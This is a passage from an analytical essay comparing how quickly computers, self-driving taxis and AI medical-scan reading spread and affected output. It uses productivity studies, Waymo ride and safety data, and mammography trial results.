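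The calculations in the 2018 draft, which the published version revised, do not support reading the Solow paradox as the bottom of the J and the boom of the late 1990s as its upstroke. The gap between true and recorded productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, because computer investment before then was too small a part of the economy. At the end of the 1990s firms were spending so heavily on software that recorded growth was too low by about 1.6 points, so the real boom was even bigger than the recorded one. The correction also makes the later slowdown larger. Recorded annual growth in total factor productivity was 1.23 points lower in 2005–17 than in 1995–2004, and corrected growth was 1.68 points lower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not remove the slowdown, and add that this result depends on m staying constant. The J-curve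 is a good reason to think that the statistics miss a lot of what firms build, but it does poorly at explaining when growth rose and fell.

### Rival explanations of the delay

Triplett, writing in 1998, reviewed seven explanations of the paradox. The simplest was that there were not enough computers. Solow saw them everywhere, but they made up about 2 per cent or less of the country's physical capital, too small a share to add much to growth. Oliner and Sichel made this argument in 1994, estimating that computers added about 0.2 percentage points a year. Even when they assumed that computers earned far higher returns than other equipment, the estimate rose only to 0.3 or 0.4. The argument held up in 2000, when firms had far more computers. Oliner and Sichel applied essentially the same method and found a much larger contribution, just as recorded growth rose.

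This explains why computers had not sped up growth by 1987, but not why growth had slowed since 1973. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was "not a computer problem". Part of the paradox came from expecting computers to reverse a slowdown that had other causes.

The most popular explanation was that the statistics missed the computer's effects. Banks and insurers used computers heavily, and it is hard even to define what a bank produces. But poor measurement lowers recorded growth only if it gets worse over time. The obvious reason for it to get worse was the shift from goods to services, which was already well under way before computers. Triplett points out that more than half of American workers were outside farming, mining, manufacturing and construction in 1940. The boom after 1995 also showed up in the same kind of statistics. Syverson showed in a 2017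 paper that unmeasured gains from digital goods were probably too small to explain the slowdown after 2004.

Others suspected the opposite error, that the statistics overstated the number of computers. Edward Denison argued that official computer prices fell implausibly fast, which would inflate the measured quantity of computers bought. Triplett answered that French statisticians had found similar falls, and that car prices had also dropped steeply early in the twentieth century, before the government began to track them.

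David's explanation is slow reorganisation, and a strong point in its favour is that he published it five years before growth sped up. In Oliner and Sichel's estimate, 0.32 points of the speed-up came from greater efficiency outside computers and chips. Firms learning to use their machines better would produce such a gain, but so would a strong economy, in which firms work their staff and equipment harder.

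Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made that objection in a June 1999 paper. After removing his estimates of the effects of the business cycle and of changes in price measurement, he found that growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Computer manufacturing accounted for all of that rise, leaving no speed-up among the firms that bought the computers. Output per hour in computer factories was growing by about 35 per cent a year, up from 25 per cent, and computers had risen from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent of business output. Their contribution to growth had therefore risen by 0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1 = 0.3 points.

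After the government revised its national accounts in October 1999, Gordon recalculated and found that underlying growth had risen by 0.5 percentage points. Computer makers still accounted for about 0.3 points, so some of the gain was now coming from elsewhere. Later growth also weakened his case, because a mostly cyclical boom should have ended with the 2001 recession. Syverson's average growth in output per hour for 1995 to 2004 is higher than Oliner and Sichel's for 1996 to 1999. This suggests that output per hour grew at least as fast after 1999 as before, although later data revisions may account for some of the difference. Firms had also cut back on hardware after the dot-com crash, and growth that continued despite this is easier to explain if they were still learning to use what they had already bought.

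Gordon was closer to right about the future. He argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity and would not have such good results, and the figures since 2004 have mostly been consistent with his view. This does not contradict David, because reorganising a business around computers may raise its productivity only once, over several years, with no further gain until someone invents a better way to use them. The gain from computers seems to have been real but late and brief, and the surge from electric factories also shows up most clearly in a single decade.

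### What people could have known at the time

The dates below follow the personal computer. Counting from the mainframe would put the first two much earlier.

| Arrival date | For computers | When people could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Microprocessor, 1971 | At once, though not how much it would matter |
| First usable product | Affordable personal computers, 1980s | At once |
| Adoption threshold | 1% of capital in the median sector, 1971 | Decades later, since the calculation uses 1996 prices |
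| Heavy use | Business investment in computers more than quadruples, 1995–99 | Within a year or so |
| Measurable effect on output | Output per hour speeds up from the end of 1995 | About 2000 |

In 1987 Solow could see the first two dates and, roughly, the spread of computers through offices. He could not have seen the last date, and even people living through it missed it. In May 1998, well over two years into the speed-up, Triplett was still weighing explanations for its absence. That July, Bakos (1998) wrote in *Science* that economists were puzzled to find only modest productivity growth when information technology made up 30 per cent of new investment by some estimates. Gordon's paper denying any gain to computer users came out in summer 1999. Oliner and Sichel published their first draft in February 2000, and a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, *Information Technology and the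 U.S. Productivity Revival*, later described a consensus that making and using the technology had both contributed.

Some of the delay came from a mismatch in the data. Economists can measure output by adding up spending or incomes, and in theory the totals match. Between 1995 and 1999, the income measure grew about half a percentage point a year faster than the spending measure, a gap half as big as the speed-up economists were trying to detect.

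They were also slow to see the boom end. Oliner and Sichel correctly suspected in 2000 that a sizeable part of the gain would last for several years. But in January 2005, a few months after the boom had ended, Jovanovic and Rousseau were still forecasting that growth would be faster in the first half of the century than in the 1950s and 1960s.

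## Self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Economists dated the arrival of electricity and computers mostly in hindsight. But robotaxis are still near the start of their spread, and companies have publicly predicted their arrival since 2012, so we can compare the predictions with what happened. The main companies are Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), Amazon's Zoox, Tesla, and Cruise, which General Motors (GM) closed in 2024.

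### Promises and results

The US military's research agency, DARPA, started the modern effort to build driverless vehicles with three races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could finish a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert, but the best entry got just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles finished a race on the streets of a disused air force base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars.

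Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. By autumn 2010 its cars had completed ten 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel taking over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. By then, executives across the industry were giving dates for when self-driving cars would arrive.

| Year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expects ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
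| 2017 | GM plans robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | GM's Cruise opens to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and closes in December 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo agrees to buy up to 62,000 minivans | Waymo's whole fleet is 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 |
| 2019 | Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla starts a service in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat |
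| 2026 | Waymo's co-chief executive outlines a path to 1 million rides a week within the year | Waymo gives over half a million a week in November |

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls being excited when Fiat Chrysler announced the minivan agreement on 31 May 2018. Lee, a journalist, had started to follow the industry closely a year earlier because he thought self-driving cars were about to become a large business. The agreement was for up to 62,000 minivans, but eight years later Waymo's whole fleet, counting every model, was 7 per cent of that number. The fleet figure comes from a recall of all the company's vehicles, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The latest promise in the table is 1 million weekly trips by the end of 2026, reported in February in *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips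 in 2026* (Claims Journal, 2026). In early December, Waymo was about halfway to that target.

These examples are typical. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, keeps a chart of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those has come true, even late, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

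Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise was slow to tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permits. GM halted the service late that year and shut it down in December 2024. Many smaller companies have given up too. The number of companies with a permit to test self-driving cars in California with a driver on board has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, according to a California State Assembly paper.

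### Why the demonstrations misled

A taxi company needs cars that almost never fail. A demonstration shows that a car can complete a trip, but a short run is very weak evidence of that reliability. Suppose a car fails at random, r times per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is e^(−rn), which drops to 5 per cent when rn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a failure, we can rule out with 95 per cent confidence only failure rates above about 3/n.

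Even if Stanford's car had made no mistakes in its 132 miles, it could still have been failing once every 44 miles. Google's 1,000 miles would rule out failures more frequent than one every 333 miles. Americans have about one road death every 80 million miles, so by the same reasoning a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

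The remaining faults also become harder to find. A situation that comes up once every thousand miles will appear about ten times in 10,000 miles of testing, but one that comes up once every million miles needs about 10 million miles of testing to appear as often. Engineers find and fix the common faults first, so early progress looks fast. After that, each tenfold cut in failures takes roughly ten times as much driving just to find the faults.

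Rare situations are often odd combinations of ordinary things. In November 2025 a delivery truck stopped outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up, and it tried twice more before turning round. He thinks a person had by then given it directions remotely. A human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill, and turned round at once.

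Some failures appear only when a company has many cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, which probably would not have happened with ten cars. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service.

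### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo's growth since 2024 has been the best evidence that robotaxis work as a business. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in 2026, in 15 markets. *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) and *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs) report the milestones in between.

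| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| About March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

The doubling time has roughly doubled at each step. Waymo still gave its total as "over half a million" in November, eight months after reaching that level. Companies tend to announce round numbers, so the real figure may be well above 500,000, but it has probably not come close to doubling again.

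More detailed data are available for California, where Waymo must report its activity to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) analyses the filing for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

| California, July to September 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million, down 3% on the previous quarter and up 53% on the year |
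| Rides in September | 1.53 million, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on the year |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million, up 18% on the previous quarter |
| Miles without a rider | 47.9%, up from 41.1% |
| Average trip with a passenger | 4.25 miles |
| Remote assistance stops | 161,824, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Collisions | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

Hubbard prefers the September comparison because protests in Los Angeles reduced ridership in the summer of 2025. If the national total was near 500,000, about 70 per cent of Waymo's rides were in California.

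The rise in empty miles could mean that Waymo added cars faster than customers, or that it was moving cars to prepare for new areas. Either way, the extra driving costs money. Remote assistance stops, in which Waymo's staff help a car from a distance, happened about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides. They rose in line with total miles, including empty ones. The rate per mile was therefore the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars did not become more independent by this measure.

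The collision rate improved much more. Waymo had 291 collisions in the previous quarter on fewer miles, or about 10 per million miles. The count includes any contact, however slight, so we can't compare it with police statistics for human drivers. In Los Angeles County, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. About 80 per cent of the Waymo crashes there in 2026 caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1 per cent a suspected serious one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

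### The freeway ban

For years Waymo kept its passengers off freeways, even where this made trips longer. It began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has described freeway driving as very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to Clubic's French article on Waymo's trouble with freeways, *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

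In April and May 2026 several Waymo cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the fault, and gradually returned to freeways from the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

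California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other cities, and said that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones. It continued to operate on city streets as before.

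Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November while still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Clubic, citing a federal document, counts 11 cases since 1 October of Waymo cars driving in lanes closed for roadworks. Three happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed where its cars could drive to prevent such cases. Waymo has more experience than any other American company and had known about the fault for six months, but had not fixed it. Similarly, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses with their lights flashing, and most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining came after the fix.

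Freeways are harder partly because of speed. On a city street, a car that meets a situation it can't handle can usually brake. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as far to stop from 100 kilometres an hour as from 40. At the higher speed it also covers 28 metres every second, which leaves little time for a remote operator to answer. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, suspects that another cause is Waymo's move from rules written by engineers to an AI system that learns driving from examples. He thinks Waymo's cars have since been mishandling subtle details, such as a gap between two traffic cones. A system that learns from examples can go wrong when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar setting.

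### Tesla and Zoox

By one count, Tesla has caught up with Waymo in Texas. The state's register of automated vehicles listed 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles on 10 November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Tesla had 42 in late May. Its November total included 573 Cybercabs, a model it designed as a robotaxi.

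Registration permits a company to run a vehicle, but the register does not show how many of the cars carry passengers, in which cities, or how many trips they make. Some are in testing or out of service. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides and 4,488 vehicles imply about 110 rides a week per car, or 16 a day. A fair comparison with Tesla would need the same figure for its cars.

Tesla's approach is to improve a driver-assistance system, in cars it sells to the public, until it no longer needs the driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called this route a "false summit" in August 2026, without naming Tesla. Waymo is a competitor, but the effect of rare failures supports its argument, since a system that needs help once in 1,000 miles can be excellent at assisting a driver and still be dangerous as a taxi. Tesla has nevertheless made progress since Brooks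 wrote in January 2026 that only Waymo and Zoox mattered. Teslarati reports that Tesla's rides without a human supervisor have spread from Austin to San Antonio and Dallas. Federal regulators opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Zoox builds vehicles with no steering wheel. At the start of 2026 it was offering free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Brooks put it about two years behind Waymo.

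### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to score them every January until 2050, and he has never changed the original text. He labelled most of them NET ("no earlier than" a given year) and others BY a given year or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050).

He thinks people confuse four speeds: those of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment, and change spreading through the whole economy. A demonstration in 2005 was research. Executives and journalists then produced hype much faster than anyone could build cars, and many people mistook the speed of the hype for the speed of deployment. His distinction is close to the one between capability, adoption and effects on output, with hype added.

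| Prediction from January 2018 | Date | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Brooks says that no service has met it, because people still help the cars remotely |
| Such services, in cars that people also drive at other times, in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo passed 10 markets in 2026, but nobody drives its cars privately |
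| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo is in 15 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something very similar in San Francisco |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Not yet due |

Brooks's predictions were much more accurate than the executives'. He expected a slow start, and 50 cities before 2028 still looks out of reach, since Waymo would have to more than triple its total in a year. But he underestimated Waymo's pace in 2026, when he expected it to reach 10 US cities and it reached 15.

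The method also favours pessimists. A NET prediction can fail only if something happens early, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every invention would rarely be wrong. Brooks judges himself more strictly than his rule requires. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30 per cent of US sales no earlier than 2027, and he now calls this far too optimistic because their share was still below 8 per cent in early 2025.

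A more serious objection is that he changes his criteria when his predictions appear to fail. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He did not mark the prediction wrong. He had added a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened but people behind the scenes are doing part of the work. His 2018 entry required only a driverless service with free choice of stops, "even in a restricted geographical area", and did not mention remote staff.

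Brooks answers that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean a car that needed no human control, on board or remote, and that the companies quietly lowered the standard. His objection has some merit, and he also points out that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. But by his own account Waymo's remote staff give the car high-level instructions and do not steer it, so the cars may well meet even the older definition. He also wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, whereas the California filing shows one assistance stop every 200 miles. The filing may leave out help that cars receive without stopping, so the true rate could lie in between. It is hard to argue that driverless taxis have not arrived in San Francisco, where passengers already ride in them.

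### How small a share of driving

Half a million rides a week sounds like a lot. To compare it with all American driving, we need miles. Taking California's average trip of 4.25 miles as typical of the country,

500,000 rides × 4.25 miles × 52 weeks = 110 million passenger-carrying miles a year.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 110 million miles are about 0.003 per cent of the total. The service would have to grow about 300-fold to reach 1 per cent. Counting empty miles would roughly double its current share.

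Waymo's rides grew tenfold in about two years. At that pace, a 300-fold increase would take 2 × log₁₀ 300 ≈ 5 years, until around the end of 2031. At California's recent growth of 50 per cent a year, it would take ln 300 / ln 1.5 ≈ 14 years, until about 2040. California's rate in its record week in September was only about 8 per cent above its April peak. That pace amounts to growth of about 20 per cent a year, at which a 300-fold increase would take 31 years.

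These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume a constant growth rate, but the doubling times above have been getting longer, and September's figures predate the freeway ban. They also assume that the logistic curve's ceiling is well above 1 per cent. Taxis and ride-hailing cars do only a small part of American driving, so reaching that ceiling would require robotaxis to replace trips that people now make in their own cars.

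A 300-fold increase would also take about 1.3 million vehicles if each drove as many miles with passengers as Waymo's do today. If Musk's million robotaxis had appeared in 2020 and matched that mileage, they would have carried passengers for about 0.75 per cent of all miles driven.

### Five dates for robotaxis

| Arrival date | For robotaxis |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Five vehicles finish DARPA's desert course, 2005 |
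| First usable product | Waymo's driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix, 2020 |
| Adoption threshold | 1% of US miles: not reached, and somewhere from 2031 to the 2050s on the extrapolations above |
| Heavy use | No sign of it among passengers |
| Measurable effect on output | Not reached |

Fifteen years passed between the breakthrough in self-driving and the first usable product, which is unusual. Most of the delay for robotaxis so far came before people could buy a ride, whereas the long wait with electricity came after the first product went on sale.

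Heavy use is harder to judge because nobody publishes what share of Waymo customers' travel is by robotaxi. Brooks, who lives in San Francisco and follows the industry closely, took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, or about one every two weeks. Even in California, Waymo's miles with passengers are about 0.02 per cent of all miles driven.

Robotaxis are also too small to show up in national output. Alphabet reports Waymo within a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Even if all that revenue were Waymo's, it would come to about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.005 per cent of an economy of more than $30 trillion. Robotaxis may already have local effects. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived,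 according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*), though a before-and-after comparison can't show that Waymo was the cause.

### Is driving a fair precedent for generative AI?

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. Insiders were confident then, the demonstrations were impressive, and large orders seemed to confirm both, but Waymo took another six years to reach even 50,000 rides a week. If AI developers are making the same mistake, their forecasts are years too early, even if they are right about where the technology is heading.

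Lee's comparison is weak as a prediction that AI capability would stall, but much better as a warning about work that nobody checks. Robotaxis had hardly any customers in 2018, while millions of people were already using chatbots when Lee wrote, and AI has improved quickly since, as METR's time horizons show. But those horizons require success only half the time, which is enough for a demonstration but not for unsupervised work. Self-driving cars could do most of the job by 2010, and developers have spent the years since on the small remainder.

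Another reason to expect generative AI to spread faster than robotaxis is that people can check its output before using it. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten may still save time, since the user can read a draft and throw it away. A car that completes only nine trips in ten is useless, and a driving error can kill someone within seconds. The difference shrinks when a company lets an AI agent send payments or change live software on its own.

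A robotaxi service also needs vehicles. At 110 rides a week per car, another 500,000 weekly rides would require about 4,500 more cars, plus depots, chargers and cleaners. A chatbot runs on phones and computers that people already own. Its developer has to pay for data centres, but one data centre can serve customers in many cities.

Regulators also grant permission place by place. To expand within California, Waymo needed the DMV to approve the new territory and the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, the subject of an August 2026 letter (CPUC, 2026). The approval covered 18 counties, and three months later the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in all of them. Some officials in San Diego want power over where the cars may go. Most office uses of AI need no such licence, though hospitals, banks and courts have their own rules.

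These differences suggest that driving is a reasonable guide to how long companies will need to supervise generative AI, but not to how fast people will start using it. Sceptics also have reason to be careful, since anyone who concluded from Cruise's troubles in late 2023 that robotaxis had failed would have missed Waymo's tenfold growth, which began within months.

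## Machine reading of medical scans

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Reading scans seems well suited to machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and like self-driving it is one of the technology's older uses. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that machines would soon read scans better than doctors. Ten years later, most British radiology departments use AI, and Britain has a growing shortage of radiologists.

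### Hinton's advice

At a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. He said it was "completely obvious" that in five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, though "it might be ten years". A slightly paraphrased version in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* also includes his reason, that software can get far more experience than a person, and his remark that there were already plenty of radiologists.

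The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his recommendation that hospitals stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the recommendation also depends on what else radiologists do, how many scans other doctors order, and who is liable for a mistake.

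In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images.

### Products, pay and jobs

Companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell this kind of software in the United States. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them for radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Demand for radiologists rose as well. The British figures below come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, and the Mayo Clinic figures from Radiology Business' *NY Times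 revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The figures for American pay and training posts come from an essay by Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices the FDA authorised in the year, all specialties | 18 (2016) | 335 (2025) |
| UK radiology departments using AI | 69% (2024) | 75% (2025) |
| US radiology training posts | about 1,160 (2024) | 1,208, a record (2025) |
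| Average income of a US radiologist | about $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, Minnesota | about 260 (2016) | 400 (2025) |
| UK shortfall of senior radiologists | 29% (2024) | 32% (2025) |

American consumer prices rose by about a third between 2015 and 2025, so radiologists' real pay rose by only about a tenth. Mousa also reports record vacancy rates. The British shortfall of 2,313 full-time posts, by contrast, is the number of extra radiologists the College thinks the country needs for safe care. In 2025, 38 per cent of departments had a hiring freeze, so many hospitals that are short of radiologists cannot pay for more.

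Figures on the use of AI are patchier. About a quarter of American hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* describes a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, 36 per cent of whom used AI every day. Over half of British radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had not changed their workload.

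### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that the software works comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In a randomised trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*) assigned 105,934 women to this method or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

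| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer who got a negative result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures in the top row are from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. They give a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 per cent.

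The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between a clear screening and the next one. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported the 12 per cent as an established reduction.

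The gain in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78 per cent. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the interval rate should have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000, but it fell by only 0.2. Most of them would probably have appeared later, or never. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating slow-growing cancers that would have done no harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

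The trial had already shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. According to another review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of mammograms went to a single radiologist. For every 1,000 mammograms, that means 1,100 readings (900 + 2 × 100) instead of 2,000, or 45 per cent fewer. Nearly all the saving came from dropping the second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. This saving is not available where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in a Korean study that found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support.

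Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing Hinton's prediction. Software working alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). AI has also done well in ordinary practice. In Denmark's national programme, radiologists' reading workload fell by a third with AI, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

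### Why the job survived

A machine that automates one of a worker's tasks replaces the job only if it can also do nearly all the others, or if it saves so much time that employers need far fewer workers. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to the essay that Gans quotes. They also supervise scans, review requests for them, discuss results with other doctors and teach, and some carry out operations guided by images. A 44 per cent cut in reading, as in Sweden, would free only about 15 per cent (0.44 / 3) of such a radiologist's time.

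Most of the products are also narrow, typically looking for a single condition in a single type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would need dozens of them and would have to know which one to use on each scan. Buying them is also awkward because 68 per cent of the companies on the FDA's list have only one device, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

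Software can also do worse in a new hospital, where the scanners and patients may differ from those it was trained on. Pew Charitable Trusts found that hospitals using AI in 2022 did little testing or monitoring, so it is unclear how much worse. The American College of Radiology approved its first standard for using imaging AI only in 2026. It also runs a registry to help hospitals track how well their software works.

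Software can be equally accurate in a test and in a hospital, yet raise a much larger share of false alarms in the hospital. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those without it. If half the patients in the test have the disease, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where 1 patient in 100 has it, the software raises an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones per 100 patients, so only 8 per cent are correct. A radiologist has to check every alarm. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, said AI was creating more work than it saved, and gave the example of software that mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour on a chest X-ray.

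The law and insurance also keep a person involved. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one software fault could harm many patients, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. In the European Union, the AI Act requires effective human supervision of diagnostic AI, and Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram. As long as a radiologist must still read the scan, the software saves little time. This probably explains much of the British result, since the software is most often used there to mark features for a radiologist to examine.

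Hospitals also need a financial reason to buy. In Black Book Research's *Black Book RSNA Flash Poll* of 212 hospital and radiology leaders, only 24 per cent of organisations using imaging AI reported a clear, measured financial return. Software adds to a hospital's costs if the hospital must still pay a radiologist to read the same scan.

Finally, demand for scans can grow as reading them takes less time. If each scan takes 10 per cent less of a radiologist's time but doctors order over 11 per cent more scans, radiologists spend more time reading in total. José Luis del Cura, who runs a radiology department in Spain, told Xataka that AI had often raised demand for radiologists' reports. This is his impression, and data that isolate the effect are hard to find. In Britain, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9 per cent a year over the past five years, and the number of radiologists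 by 3.9 per cent. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the growth in demand to an ageing population and to changes in treatment that call for more scans.

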